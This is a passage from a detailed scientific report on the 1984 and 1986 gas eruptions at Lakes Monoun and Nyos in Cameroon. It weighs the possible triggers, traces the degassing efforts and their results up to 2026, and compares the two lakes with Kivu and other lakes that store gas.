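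"Undisturbed sediment" should no longer count as evidence that the eruption was limnic, but this does not make the volcanic hypothesis viable again. Steep crater walls can shed sediment without a volcano, especially when large waves are breaking on the shore, and a slide would not explain the missing heat or sulphur.

### Why the cause mattered

Zhang and Kling note that the choice between the volcanic and stored-gas hypotheses had direct political and economic consequences. If a volcanic eruption had caused the disaster, the government could not have prevented another one. It could only have kept people away from the lake and watched for warning signs. Stored gas can be measured in a sample of bottom water, and engineers can remove it. In 1987, Kling and colleagues recommended removing it by controlled pumping of deep water to the surface. Whether survivors could safely go home also depended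 partly on which hypothesis was right, and Fomine counts 4,133 of them in temporary camps and hospitals in the first week.

Treating the lake as a volcano when it was really a store of gas would have been the worse mistake, because the gas would have stayed in place while the springs added more every year. The opposite mistake would have wasted money on degassing pipes and given people false confidence.

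### What set the eruptions off

Investigators agree that the gas was already in the lake, but this does not settle which of the possible triggers released it, or whether it needed a trigger at all.

A landslide is the most popular explanation for what triggered the Nyos eruption. The American team found a fresh scar on the lake's western cliffs, and Pratt describes a slide of hundreds of tons of rock as the likely trigger. The investigators were more cautious. Tuttle and colleagues say the slide could have happened before, during or after the eruption, and they found no sign of it in the shape of the lake bed below. Pratt adds that the trigger at Monoun has never been determined, although the original investigators did propose a landslide there.

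The evidence at Nyos is mostly against an earthquake. A recording station at Kumba, 220 km to the south-west, picked up no significant tremors before or during the event. Large boulders still sat perched on high points around the lake, household goods remained neatly stacked in many homes, and survivors did not describe a shock. A very weak local tremor remains possible, but the evidence rules out an earthquake strong enough to shake the shelves. At Monoun, *Origin of the lethal gas burst from Lake Monoun, Cameroun* suggests that an earthquake may have accompanied the underwater landslide.

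Heavy rain fell on Nyos early that evening, which is consistent with cold rain as the trigger. Tassi and Rouwet report that Kanari in 1989 and Giggenbach in 1990 each proposed that unusually cold rainwater, at about 18.5 °C, sank into the lake. In Giggenbach's version, it pushed gas-rich water upward. Fresh water at that temperature is about 1 kg per cubic metre denser than fresh water at 23 °C, so it could sink through the upper lake if it did not mix on the way. But roughly a third of one per cent of dissolved carbon dioxide raises water's density by about as much, so the rain would have stopped near the top of the gas-rich water. It could have released gas only if the water there was already close to saturation.

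Wind could have triggered the eruption from a distance by setting up internal waves, which travel along the boundary between light and heavy water inside a lake and may hardly show at the surface. Cotel calculated in 1999, from experiments in layered tanks, that wind near a lake could cause mixing between deep and shallow water even where the layering is strong. The air at Nyos was calm by 9:30 p.m., but this is weak evidence against wind because internal waves can continue after the wind drops. Nobody measured any waves in the lake, and Kling and colleagues said they could not yet estimate their possible height.

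The remaining possibility is that the water reached saturation and began to bubble without an external trigger. Tietze proposed this for Nyos in 1987, and Kusakabe and colleagues proposed it for Monoun in 2008. In support, the water at 58 m in Monoun was very close to saturation in January 2003. Mouhamed and colleagues consider spontaneous release the most plausible mechanism because gas kept flowing into both lakes after the eruptions. However, that inflow shows only that a lake would eventually reach saturation, and a landslide or a storm could have set off the eruption before then.

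Evans and colleagues suggested in 1994 that a seasonal weakening of the layers, a landslide and a seiche could all have contributed to the eruption at Nyos.

Both eruptions came in mid-August, six days apart in the calendar. Tassi and Rouwet call this striking because the lakes' layering is weakest then. In the rainy season, clouds keep the sun off the water and cooler rain falls on it. Pratt reports that Kling has also pointed to a fall in regional air temperatures over the years before the eruptions.

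The pattern suggests that weather played some part, but there were only two eruptions, and two unrelated eruptions would fall in the same calendar month about one time in twelve. Summer is also not the main season for deep mixing. *The comparative limnology of Lakes Nyos and Monoun, Cameroon* reports that the upper water of both lakes mixes down to the gas-rich layer in the winter dry season, when nights are cool. Summer storms cause a second, more variable period of mixing, which only occasionally gets that deep at Monoun. Even if August matters, the timing does not identify one trigger, since heavy rain cools the surface, comes with wind and loosens slopes.

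### A vent at the bottom of Lake Monoun

The most detailed recent account of a trigger concerns Monoun. Ohba, Oginuma and colleagues (2022), in *A Depression Containing CO2-Enriched Water at the Bottom of Lake Monoun, Cameroon*, started from a 2014 sonar map of the lake floor. In the eastern basin, where the lake is about 100 m deep, they found several hollows and mounds close to the steep sides. One hollow, named D1, is only 1.2 m deeper than the floor around it.

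In February and March 2015 they lowered a probe into the hollows and collected water from D1 in a syringe of potassium hydroxide, which keeps the carbon dioxide from escaping on the way up. The water in D1 was warmer than the rest and held about 275 millimoles (12 g) of dissolved carbon dioxide per litre, compared with about 160 millimoles in ordinary water near the bottom. D1 is evidently a vent through which gas-rich water enters the lake.

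That water was still not saturated with carbon dioxide, whose pressure came to 8.2 bar against about 10 bar from the water and air above. But methane adds to the pressure. Earlier measurements near the bottom of Monoun had put carbon dioxide's share of the gas pressure at 63% and methane's at 37%. If the same holds in the vent:

P = 8.2 bar / 0.63 ≈ 13 bar

This exceeds the pressure at that depth, so bubbles should form. Ohba and colleagues conclude that bubbles were always present at the bottom of D1 and that some rose in August 1984. When these reached a depth of about 50 m, they would have dragged the surrounding water slowly upward. In an earlier computer simulation of Monoun, water rising at little more than 1 cm per second at that depth could start an eruption. The rising water would then have drawn in more gas-rich water from below, as in the plumes that Woods and Phillips modelled.

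Ohba and colleagues suggest that the landslide was a result of the eruption, which began above D1 and sent a wave against the nearby shore, causing it to collapse. This would explain why a mound of about 6,000 cubic metres, which seems to have slumped from the eastern shore, lies beside D1. If the landslide came first, their closeness is a coincidence. The mound's volume, spread over the basin's area of about 102,000 square metres at 50 m, would have lifted the water there by only 6 cm. Falling sediment would also have carried water down to higher pressure, where gas is less likely to escape.

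Mouhamed and colleagues take the model to mean that deep water need not be supersaturated for Monoun to erupt, so eruptions could be more frequent than the inflow of gas would suggest. They are right about the water near the bottom, but the model still assumes that the water at about 50 m was saturated. A lake with no saturated water would not erupt in this way. The vent, which is the trigger in this model, had probably been running long before 1984, so the date of the eruption would have depended mainly on when the water at 50 m became saturated.

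This explanation has some weak points. Ohba and colleagues inferred the bubbles from pressures rather than observing them. Their sum also assumes that water from the vent has the same share of methane as ordinary deep water. If the vent supplies little methane, the total could fall below 10 bar. Bubbles would then have to climb nearly 50 m through unsaturated water, where, by Zhang and Kling's calculations, they tend to shrink and dissolve. The starting conditions also come from measurements made in 2003, nineteen years after the eruption. Monoun did not erupt in 2003, although the vent was presumably active then too.

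Tassi and Rouwet hold that historical data on the two eruptions "cannot and will never resolve the precise triggering mechanism". "Never" may be too strong, since the map of Monoun shows that new evidence can still emerge, but nothing comparable has appeared at Nyos. The news accounts that name a landslide or an earthquake as the trigger there are more certain than the evidence allows. Zhang and Kling add that the trigger may differ from one eruption to the next and matters little for understanding why lakes erupt.

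### What people knew before August 1986

Before 1984, the only eruptions scientists knew to be driven by dissolved gas were volcanic, although they had already measured a huge store of gas in Lake Kivu in East Africa. When 37 people died at Monoun, the authorities first suspected a massacre, then a disease or a biological weapon, and quarantined the bodies. Big Think recounts that the American embassy sent Sigurdsson to investigate. He found a very large amount of carbon dioxide in the deep water, but no sulphur, warming or disturbance of the lake bed.

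Tuttle and colleagues date this evaluation to seven months after the deaths, in March 1985, and report its conclusion that carbon dioxide from the lake caused them. *Lethal gas bursts from Cameroon Crater Lakes* (1987) gives the reason for rejecting a volcanic cause. Although the carbon came from the mantle, the water showed no sulphur or other trace of hot volcanic gas. So investigators had concluded, about seventeen months before Nyos erupted, that a lake could release enough carbon dioxide to kill people.

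Few people could have read the full paper by Sigurdsson's group before the Nyos disaster, because it was still in press when the American team wrote its report on Nyos and came out in 1987. The published version describes gas building up gradually, followed by an overturn, which is the limnic hypothesis in outline, but it is unclear how much of this the group had worked out by August 1986. Earlier publication would have given officials and other scientists a reason to ask what lay at the bottom of Cameroon's other crater lakes, though it might not have saved anyone at Nyos.

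One scientist had come very close to discovering the danger. In May 1985 Kling brought up water from a depth of only 2.5 m in Monoun and saw it fizz. He took his surface samples from Nyos in the same month. Kling and colleagues report the fizzing as unpublished data in a note to their 1987 paper.

People in the region had stories about dangerous lakes. The anthropologist Eugenia Shanklin told the American team of local legends that might describe at least three earlier cases of exploding lakes or mass deaths. According to Mouhamed and colleagues, she wrote in 1989 about "maleficent" lakes in the Monoun area. She had gathered oral accounts there between 1981 and 1986, starting before either disaster. Ohba and colleagues relate that in some of these accounts, a lake exploded and the people living nearby moved away. They connect these accounts with a second hollow and mound in Monoun, which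 they think an earlier eruption left behind. Pratt also mentions a local belief that certain springs killed frogs and birds. Carbon dioxide could kill them by collecting in a hollow around a spring.

No one could have learned from these accounts which lake to fear, or when. They were also mixed with other explanations. Fomine reports that after the disaster, people at Nyos blamed the anger of a chief who had died in 1983, because his family had kept back the cow he had chosen for a ritual. Others believed Israel and Cameroon had tested a bomb. But the older stories did contain the one piece of information the scientists lacked, that lakes in this region might have killed people before.

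The danger at Nyos was harder for villagers to detect than for scientists, because villagers could not see the gas and had no means of testing deep water. Scientists could test it, and from March 1985 a few of them also had a reason to.

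## Measuring and removing the gas at Nyos and Monoun, 1986 to 2026

After August 1986, researchers returned to both lakes many times to measure the gas in the deep water. They now knew about the gas, but it kept accumulating for about fifteen years before anyone installed permanent equipment to remove it.

### What the surveys found

Carbon dioxide kept flowing into both lakes after the eruptions. Kusakabe, Ohba and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of CO2 in Lakes Monoun and Nyos, Cameroon*, compared surveys over 21 years and found that gas built up at Nyos at a constant rate from 1986 to 2001. In January 2001 the lake held 14.8 billion moles, or about 651,000 tonnes at 44 g per mole. This was more than twice the lowest estimate of what escaped in 1986 but less than the other estimates. Kusakabe, Nagao and colleagues (2003), in *Lakes Nyos and Monoun, Cameroon*, put the recharge at about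 100 million moles, or 4,400 tonnes, a year.

Most of this gas was left over from before the eruption. By about 2007, degassing had lowered the content to 80% of the peak, slightly below the level Kusakabe and colleagues estimated for late 1986. The eruption must therefore have left more than half a million tonnes in the lake. Recharge up to 2001 then added between a tenth and a quarter.

Gas built up much faster in the deepest water than in the lake as a whole. Saturation at 206 m rose from 50% in 1990 to 73% in 2001. At that pace it would have reached 100% in about 2014, though a straight line is a crude forecast. Anyone who tracked only the total tonnage would have seen a modest rise and missed how quickly the bottom water was nearing saturation.

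Monoun held far less gas than Nyos but was closer to erupting. Ohba and colleagues give its gas content in 2003 as 0.61 billion moles, or 27,000 tonnes, about a twenty-fourth of the peak at Nyos. *Degassing Lakes Nyos and Monoun* (Kling, Evans and colleagues, 2005) reports gas pressures of up to 8.3 bar at Monoun and 15.6 bar at Nyos, with saturation as high as 97%. The 97% must refer to Monoun, because 15.6 bar at the bottom of Nyos is only about 74% of saturation. At 97% saturation, water 58 m down would have had to rise only 2 m before bubbles could form.

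Recharge at Monoun was less steady than at Nyos. Kusakabe and colleagues found that it slowed after 1996. Mouhamed and colleagues cite an estimate of 17 million moles a year for 1989 to 1992 and a later one of 8.4 million.

### How researchers measure the gas

Water from the bottom of Nyos loses most of its gas on the way to the surface, so an ordinary sample bottle is of little use for measuring it. At Monoun, Ohba and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the water into a syringe of potassium hydroxide, which converts the carbon dioxide to carbonate that stays dissolved. They weighed the syringe before and after sampling to find how much lake water it had drawn in, usually about 30 ml, then measured the carbon in the laboratory.

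Measurements of the gas dissolved in water samples have an error of about 2.5 millimoles per litre. Bottom water at Nyos held about 350 millimoles per kilogram in the early 2000s, so the error there was less than 1%. Between the sampled depths, researchers estimate the gas concentration from the readings of a probe that records temperature, electrical conductivity and acidity every second as it sinks.

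This method misses the pressure that methane adds. Issa, Ohba and colleagues (2013) used a portable gas analyser at both lakes and estimated, in *Contribution of methane to total gas pressure in deep waters*, that methane accounts for about 19% of the gas pressure at Nyos. A gas-pressure probe includes methane because it measures the combined pressure of all the dissolved gases. It typically has a gauge behind a membrane that lets gas through but not liquid water.

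Yoshida, Issa and colleagues (2010), in *An efficient method for measuring CO2 concentration in gassy lakes*, lowered a plastic hose into the deep water and let the gas drive the water up it. They calculated the concentration on the spot from the volumes of gas and water that came out, and could measure at a shallower depth by pulling the hose up. The method works only while the water holds enough gas to drive it up the hose, so it would stop giving readings as degassing succeeded.

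Sound offers a cheaper way to check on the lake. Dissolved carbon dioxide makes sound travel slightly faster in water but does not add to its electrical conductivity. *Carbon Dioxide in Lake Nyos, Cameroon, Estimated Quantitatively From Sound Speed Measurements* (2021) describes a probe weighing 9.9 kg that researchers lowered by hand on a rope in March 2016. It timed a pulse of sound over 10 cm and back. The researchers then calculated how fast sound should travel at that temperature, conductivity and pressure, and converted the difference into carbon dioxide:

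c = (v₁ − v₂) / (0.0323 − 0.000523 · T)

Here c is the concentration in millimoles per litre, v₁ and v₂ are the measured and calculated speeds in metres per second, and T is the temperature in °C. At 23 °C, a concentration of 150 millimoles per litre adds only about 3 metres per second to a speed of nearly 1,500.

The results appeared to show more gas between 140 and 200 m than a 2014 survey had found, even though the pipes had been running. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in equipment and method. Measurements using sound could therefore warn of a large build-up, but they are not yet precise enough to track a single year's recharge.

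### How a degassing pipe works

The gas leaves the lake through a long plastic pipe that hangs from a raft and reaches nearly to the lake bed. A pump first lifts bottom water up the pipe until the pressure is low enough for bubbles to form. At Nyos in 2001, bubbles formed at a depth of about 148 m.

The mixture of water and bubbles inside the pipe is lighter than the water outside, so the lake pushes more deep water in at the bottom. That water also gives off bubbles. The expanding gas then supplies the energy, so the operators can switch off the pump. The water shoots out of the top as a fountain, the gas disperses in the air, and the water falls back into the lake.

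The same bubble-driven flow powers an eruption. In the pipe, it sustains itself but stays small, because water can enter only at the lower end and the pipe's width limits how much can pass.

Operators can weaken the fountain if it becomes too energetic. A University of Bristol web page describes valves at 100 m and 140 m that let gas-poor water into the pipe, which also reduces the strain on the pipe.

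### The fear that a pipe could set off an eruption

In 1994 Freeth raised the concern that degassing might itself trigger an eruption. This was still a concern in 2003, when the science journalist Kevin Krajick reported on preparations for the pipe at Monoun. He wrote that researchers had to make sure they did not set off the gas bursts they were trying to prevent.

There were physical reasons to worry about the pipe. Water leaving the pipe has lost most of its carbon dioxide but kept its salts and iron, so it is heavier than the surface water and sinks, which stirs the upper lake. A broken pipe might also have released a stream of bubbles in the middle of the gas-rich water.

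Kling and colleagues checked this by measuring the layers at both lakes after degassing began. The pipes had not damaged the layering, and the water was becoming more stable at the depths where they were removing gas. The later survey with the sound probe suggests that the layering held because the falling water mixed the upper lake only down to the boundary with the gas-rich water. As the pipes drew off water from below, that boundary sank from about 100 m in 2014 to 120 m in 2016, so the remaining gas lay under more water.

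Kling and colleagues had only four years of data from Nyos and two from Monoun, too little to rule out a rare accident. The first months of degassing were probably the most dangerous, because saturation was highest then, and they passed without an eruption. Leaving the lakes alone was also dangerous, especially at Monoun, where some of the water was within a few per cent of saturation.

### From test pipes to three permanent ones

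Engineers installed the first permanent pipe at Nyos in January 2001, more than fourteen years after the disaster, and regular degassing began that March. Monoun's first permanent pipe followed in early 2003, more than eighteen years after the eruption there.

A French team began testing pipes in 1990, according to edie's *Scientists to detoxify Cameroonian killer lakes*, and a 195 m pipe produced a jet 30 m high. That test must have been at Nyos, since Monoun is only about 100 m deep. Mental Floss' *Killer Lakes* dates the first trials to 1992 at Monoun and 1995 at Nyos. Even by these later dates, engineers had shown that a pipe could work at Nyos about six years before they installed a permanent one.

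Money was at least part of the difficulty in removing the gas. The first permanent pipes needed funds from the Cameroonian government, an American disaster-aid office, the French embassy and a Japanese ministry. The volcanologist Michel Halbwachs of the University of Savoie had designed a 12-pipe system called the "Nyos Organ", but Nyos started with one pipe.

That pipe removed about 900 million moles of gas a year at its fastest, roughly nine times the recharge. But it worked only intermittently, and by about 2007 it had lowered the lake's gas content by only a fifth.

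The pipe was also bound to remove gas more slowly over time. It drew water from 203 m, near the bottom of the layer richest in gas, and the top of that layer sank as the pipe drained it. Once the top reached the intake, the pipe would take in water with less gas. Kusakabe and colleagues expected this within a few years and estimated that removing most of the gas would then take decades.

Kling and colleagues calculated in 2005 that one pipe at Nyos would remove only about a quarter of the remaining gas by 2015. They estimated that five pipes at Nyos and two at Monoun would remove between 75% and 99% of the remaining gas by 2010. Engineers eventually added two more pipes at Nyos. Some accounts date both to 2011, while Mouhamed and colleagues date one to 2011 and the other to 2012. At Monoun, engineers had added pipes and lowered the intake in 2006, which removed the gas much faster.

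| Lake | Date | Carbon dioxide in the lake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyos | January 2001 | 14.8 billion moles, 651,000 tonnes | Kusakabe and colleagues |
| Nyos | about 2007 | 11.8 billion moles, 521,000 tonnes | Kusakabe and colleagues |
| Nyos | 2015 | 3.9 billion moles, 172,000 tonnes | Ohba and colleagues |
| Monoun | 2003 | 0.61 billion moles, 27,000 tonnes | Ohba and colleagues |
| Monoun | 2007 | 0.25 billion moles, 11,000 tonnes | Ohba and colleagues |

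The degassing pipes also bring up iron-rich water, and Anazawa, Fantong and colleagues report in *Environmental modifications of Lake Nyos surface water by artificial degassing* that Lake Nyos turned from deep blue to reddish brown.

### How safe Nyos was in 2016

Scientists at a workshop in Yaoundé in March 2016 considered Nyos "relatively safe", according to Eos. Measurements from the same month mostly support that view. Carbon dioxide pressure was between 2 and 3 bar in most of the deep water and close to 4 bar near the bed. Adding nitrogen and the other gases included in the calculation gives about 4.7 bar near the bed, or 22% saturation. This leaves out methane, but if methane still supplied 19% of the total gas pressure, saturation would be only about 27%. Water at a depth of 140 m could have formed bubbles only if something had lifted it to about 15 m.

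The 172,000 tonnes of gas left in Lake Nyos in 2015 was close to Tuttle and colleagues' estimate of the smallest amount that could have caused the deaths of 1986. That gas could have escaped in one burst only if the whole lake had lost its layering.

*Carbon Dioxide in Lake Nyos, Cameroon, Estimated Quantitatively From Sound Speed Measurements* gives a different reason for not considering the lake safe: its layering depended mainly on dissolved carbon dioxide, which could escape. The water below 120 m was denser than the water above by about 1 kg per cubic metre. Carbon dioxide added 0.7 kg and salts 0.5 kg, while the warmth of the deep water reduced the difference slightly. The researchers recommended more degassing, until too little gas remained to pose a danger.

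### Gas build-up after degassing

The springs kept supplying gas to the lakes as the pipes removed it. The gas also drove the flow through the pipes, so the flow weakened as the gas declined. At Monoun it dropped sharply in 2010 and degassing stopped. Kusakabe, Ohba and colleagues reported in *Lakes Nyos and Monoun* in 2016 that gas had been accumulating there again since then. A USGS (US Geological Survey) web page was therefore premature in describing Monoun as completely degassed and saying that it "now poses no risk of gas release". Kusakabe and colleagues expected a similar situation at Nyos in five or six years.

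Engineers later restored the flow at Monoun with a solar-powered electric pump, which must be maintained to keep the lake safe. If the pump failed, recharge of 8.4 to 17 million moles a year would take roughly 20 to 40 years to bring the lake's gas content from its 2007 level back to its 2003 level. The lake could become dangerous sooner if the vent in its bed releases more gas than the pipe removes, which Ohba and colleagues warn may happen as the vent's output increases.

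Halbwachs's team is more optimistic about Nyos. *Final step of the 32-year Lake Nyos degassing adventure* (2020) argues that one pipe, installed in 2001 and refurbished in 2011, could match the natural recharge if it ran continuously. A simple balance shows what this would require:

R = Q · C

To remove gas as fast as it enters the lake, the pipe would have to carry a flow equal to the recharge divided by the concentration of gas in the water it takes in. With a recharge of 100 million moles a year and the 150 millimoles per litre found near the bed in 2016, that is about 21 litres per second. The peak removal rate in the early 2000s implies a flow of about 82 litres per second, so one pipe running at a quarter of its early flow would be enough.

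The balance should also correct itself within limits, because a buildup of gas would strengthen the flow through the pipe and so remove more gas. But if the flow stopped altogether, as it did at Monoun, the pipe might not restart without a pump.

Halbwachs's team also wants to keep the fountain going because, they argue, a visible jet will remind scientists and officials of the danger and keep them committed to reducing it. One of the lake's most dangerous qualities in 1986 was that there was no sign at the surface of the gas below, and the jet makes up for that. But the jet's appearance is a poor guide to how much gas is left, so people still have to measure the remaining gas.

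### The weak natural dam

Nyos has a second hazard, the natural dam at its northern end. This wall of loosely cemented volcanic debris is about 50 m wide and holds back the top 40 m of the lake. Rain, wind and the lake itself are eroding it. In 2005, the Joint UNEP/OCHA Environment Unit's *Lake Nyos Dam Assessment* warned that a collapse could flood the homes of about 10,000 people in Cameroon and Nigeria and release carbon dioxide from the deep water.

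Brahic (2005) reports that engineers could remove the flood risk by lowering Lake Nyos by 40 m, but that this would trigger another gas burst, which could break the dam. The gas might escape because a lower lake would put less pressure on the deep water.

The pressure drop alone would probably not have released the gas. Lowering the lake by 40 m reduces the pressure at every remaining depth by about 3.9 bar. In 2001 that would have raised saturation in the deepest water from 73% to about 90%. Bubbles would still not have formed unless that water rose, but it would have had to rise only 18 m instead of 58 m. A violent flood might well have stirred the lake that much. At 2016 gas levels, the same drop would have left the bottom water at about a third of saturation or less, so degassing has also made the dam less dangerous.

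Forecasts of the dam's collapse have been too pessimistic so far. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Experts warn dam in Cameroon will collapse* reports that the UN team called a breach "imminent" in 2005 and expected one by 2011. It says the flood could release 50 million cubic feet of water, but apparently means cubic metres, since the top 40 m of the lake holds around 60 million cubic metres. In 2009 the head of Nigeria's emergency agency told the American broadcaster VOA that a study more than ten years old had predicted the dam would last ten years at most. In 2007 the Nigerian government approved $350 million for projects to limit the damage from a flood.

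Estimates of how long the dam will last depend partly on its age. Some geologists had put its age at a few hundred years, which would mean it was eroding quickly. Aka and Yokoyama (2013) reviewed the dispute in *Current status of the debate about the age of Lake Nyos dam*, and later work credits them with a radioactive dating that puts the lake's age at about 9,000 years. If the dam is that old, it has eroded much more slowly on average than the younger age implies, though it could still be eroding faster now. By 2013 Cameroon and the European Union were funding a project to reinforce the dam.

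### The lakes in 2026

For the fortieth anniversary, Cameroon Tribune interviewed Abdoulahi Aliou, the senior government official for the division that includes Nyos, in *Echoes Of Lake Nyos*. He said that a permanent degassing system in the middle of the lake produces a continuous, visible jet, and that technical monitoring continues. He also gave the lake's greatest depth as 210 m, unchanged, which suggests that the dam still stands. If he is right about the jet, either the flow has continued unaided past about 2022, when it was forecast to fail, or a pump now assists it.

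Isaac Konfor Njilah, a geologist at the University of Yaoundé, says in allAfrica's *Il y a 40 ans, la catastrophe du lac Nyos au Cameroun* (2026) that Lake Nyos is "very safe" for people to return to and no longer holds enough gas for a disaster on the scale of 1986. He gives no measurement, but older figures support his claim about the gas. Even if all the pipes had stopped in 2015, eleven years of recharge would have raised the lake's gas content to only about 5 billion moles, a third of the peak. The bottom water would probably still be less than half saturated.

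Officials still restrict permanent settlement around Lake Nyos, but farmers return to its fertile land in the rainy season and Fulani herders graze cattle there. People had begun going back to farm and herd by 2003, when the lake still held most of its gas. By then, scientists had set up carbon dioxide alarms at Nyos and Monoun.

Most survivors and their families live in the seven resettlement camps the government set up after the disaster. Some camps have become permanent settlements with schools, health centres and solar power, though growing families are straining the camps' resources. Aliou says many older people long to go home, but the camps are the only home that people born there have known. Tsang Emelda Njah, who was five in 1986, told Deutsche Welle, the German broadcaster that produced the allAfrica article, that she is still afraid to go near the lake because she isn't sure anyone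 has prevented another disaster.

Armed conflict has also made it harder to return. Since 2016, government forces have been fighting separatists in Cameroon's two mainly English-speaking regions, one of which includes Nyos. *The ramification of Cameroon's Anglophone crisis* calls the division around the lake a hotspot. Njilah says the insecurity has disrupted plans to resettle people and made the area difficult to reach. The insecurity could also make it harder to maintain the pipes and sample the deep water. RFI reports that monitoring remains essential because gas is still entering the lake.

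## Evidence from other lakes and from sediment

Nyos and Monoun lie on the same line of volcanoes in Cameroon, so they may not be typical of deep lakes where gas builds up. To find out, we need to know how many other lakes collect gas and what happens to it.

### How most lakes lose their gas

Many volcanic lakes receive carbon dioxide from below, but most mix too often to store much of it. Some crater lakes in Uganda mix every day, because their surface temperature changes more between day and night than over the year. Mouhamed and colleagues note that a gas eruption would be difficult there.

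Lake Ngozi in Tanzania is among the lakes richest in carbon dioxide, yet it has no layers. Hot fluids enter through its bed, which reaches 89 °C in places, and the heat helps keep the water mixed. Jolie (2019), in *Detecting gas-rich hydrothermal vents in Ngozi Crater Lake using integrated exploration tools*, used a floating chamber to measure the gas escaping at 39 points on the surface and found an average of 140 g per square metre per day. At Nyos, the recharge of 4,400 tonnes a year is about 8 g per square metre per day. Jolie took the readings near the vents, so the average for the whole lake is probably lower. Even so, a lake with a larger supply of gas than Nyos can be much safer if the gas leaves as fast as it arrives. Jolie still recommends monitoring, because a change in the magma below could suddenly add more gas.

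In cooler places, layered lakes can mix in winter. Tassi, Fazi and colleagues (2018), in *The biogeochemical vertical structure renders a meromictic volcanic lake a trap*, describe Lake Averno near Naples, which is 34 m deep and layered most of the time. When its surface water cools below about 7 °C, it can sink to the bottom and push up oxygen-free deep water. Fish die, and the lake changes colour as dissolved iron turns to rust.

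Cabassi, Tassi and colleagues (2014), in *Geosphere-Biosphere Interactions in Bio-Activity Volcanic Lakes*, report on two tropical lakes in Costa Rica. At Lake Hule, local people saw four or five fish kills between 1989 and 2002, all in the cool, windy months from December to February. The water turned from dark blue to red and smelled strongly. Río Cuarto, which is 67 m deep, turned over in 1920, again between 1978 and 1991, and then in January 1997 and February 2010.

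These lakes store gas, but a cold spell releases some of it before much has collected. The releases are small and kill fish, so people nearby know something is wrong. Nyos, which never mixed that deeply, gave no such signs. This safeguard depends on the weather, and Mouhamed and colleagues warn that climate change will probably alter how stable lakes are. A run of mild winters could let gas collect in a lake that now loses it every year.

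### Two eruptions in several hundred lakes

Tassi and colleagues cite a database of 474 volcanic lakes. Two of them, or 0.4%, are known to have had a limnic eruption. Over the past hundred years, that gives a hazard rate, the chance that a lake which has not yet erupted will do so in a given year, of roughly:

2 / (474 × 100) ≈ 1 in 24,000

Two events are too few to estimate this number precisely. Even if eruptions were independent and every lake had the same chance, the 95% range would run from about 1 in 6,600 to 1 in 200,000. The hundred-year period is also arbitrary. The authorities at Monoun first suspected a massacre, so earlier eruptions in remote places could easily have gone unrecognised.

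The average tells us little about a particular lake, because most of the 474 could never erupt in this way. *On the risk of a dissolved gas-triggered limnic eruption in Lake Kivu* (Saboorian-Jooybari and Hassanzadeh, 2025) names Nyos, Monoun and Kivu as the most prominent cases of hazardous gas stored under stable layers. Two of those three have erupted within living memory. The base rate is therefore tiny for most lakes but high for lakes like these. Nobody can tell which group a lake belongs to without sampling its deep water, and before August 1986 Nyos would have been counted among the hundreds of harmless lakes.

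The forty years without another eruption are weak evidence that the danger is low, because for more than half of that time engineers have been removing gas from the two lakes most likely to erupt.

### Looking for older eruptions in the mud

The recharge rate gives a rough idea of how often Nyos itself could erupt. At 4,400 tonnes of gas a year, replacing what the lake lost in 1986 would take about 65 years on the lowest estimate of the release and 550 on the highest. If the lake is 9,000 years old and recharge has been steady, enough gas has entered it for roughly 16 to 140 such eruptions. Mud from the lake bed could show whether they happened.

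Nobody has yet taken a long sediment core from either lake known to have erupted. At Monoun, gas bubbles in the mud blocked the sound waves of a seismic survey and spoiled the first attempt at coring. Researchers have instead looked at other lakes, often after working in Cameroon. Mouhamed and colleagues reviewed the results in 2023 and found possible traces of limnic eruptions at four sites.

| Site | Depth | Suggested gas eruptions | Other explanations |
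|---|---|---|---|
| Kivu, central Africa | 485 m | about 5,000, 4,000 and 1,000 years ago | volcanic activity or rising gas that mixed the lake without an eruption |
| Pavin, France | 92 m | about AD 600 and 1300; 1785 and 1929 | landslides without a gas eruption |
| Albano, near Rome | 167 m | between 6,800 and 4,100 years ago; about 2,350 years ago; 1829 and 1873 | snowmelt and ordinary winter mixing |
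| Monticchio, southern Italy (two lakes) | 35 and 38 m | 1810 to 1820 | unusually strong gas seepage in the area |

The most direct marker of a past eruption is an iron-rich brown layer in the sediment, which forms when deep water rises and its iron rusts and sinks to the bottom. But lakes Averno and Hule also changed colour when their waters mixed without erupting, so such a layer shows that deep water rose but doesn't prove an eruption. The degassing pipes at Nyos have probably produced a similar layer without an eruption.

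Other markers include gaps in the sediment, peaks of titanium and iron, and older mud on top of younger mud. Landslides, floods and earthquakes can produce these too.

Pavin has the most detailed record in Europe. Large slides disturbed its mud in about 600 and 1300. The lake dropped by about 13 m around the time of the earlier slide, and researchers link the later one to a mudflow that ran 9 km downstream. Mouhamed and colleagues suggest that only a limnic eruption could have made such violent waves, but that seems too strong, since a large slide into a small, steep-sided lake can make violent waves without any gas. The account from 1785 is more suggestive of a limnic eruption because it mentions a thunderous noise and orange water. But a team that studied the lake after the Nyos disaster found little volcanic gas in it.

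The case for Albano is weaker. Witnesses in 1829 and 1873 described water that seemed to boil, and minerals from the area record releases of carbon dioxide about once a century, often at the time of strong earthquakes. But in 2019 Rouwet and colleagues went through historical writings covering 2,800 years and found no clear evidence of a gas release like those in Cameroon. They call Albano an "anti-Nyos-type" lake because it loses its gas regularly in winter. At Monticchio, the evidence consists of reports of floods and dead fish, and the mud contains no clear sign of an eruption.

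Something disturbed Lake Kivu in the past. One core contains plant remains about 10,000 years old less than half a metre below the lake floor, which suggests that old sediment was stirred up and settled again. Researchers disagree about the cause. Hirslund (2020) attributes the brown layers from about 2,200 and 1,200 years ago to plumes of volcanic carbon dioxide that carried deep water upward when gas pressure was too low for an eruption. Hirslund accepts that an eruption occurred about 4,000 years ago, when a drought lowered the lake and so reduced the pressure on the gas.

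The dates and causes are still too uncertain for researchers to estimate a recurrence rate for any lake from its sediment. A good core from Monoun would help most, because it would show what a confirmed eruption leaves behind. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a lake with no markers never erupted or erupted and left no trace.

### Lake Kivu and the warning of 2005

Lake Kivu, on the border between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has by far the largest known stock of gas of any lake. It holds about 285 km³ of carbon dioxide and 62 km³ of methane, measured at 0 °C and normal pressure. The carbon dioxide weighs about 560 million tonnes, some 860 times as much as Nyos held in 2001. About 2 million people live around the lake, according to *Lake Kivu*, a web page from Eawag, the Swiss institute for water research. Saboorian-Jooybari and Hassanzadeh count 5.7 million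 in the whole catchment.

Damas measured carbon dioxide in Lake Kivu in 1935, though more than half of it escaped from the samples before the analysis. Schmitz and Kufferath also reported methane in the early 1950s, and Tietze made the first thorough survey in 1974. Kivu's gas was therefore not hidden in the way that made Nyos so dangerous, though nobody had reason to fear it before the Lake Monoun disaster.

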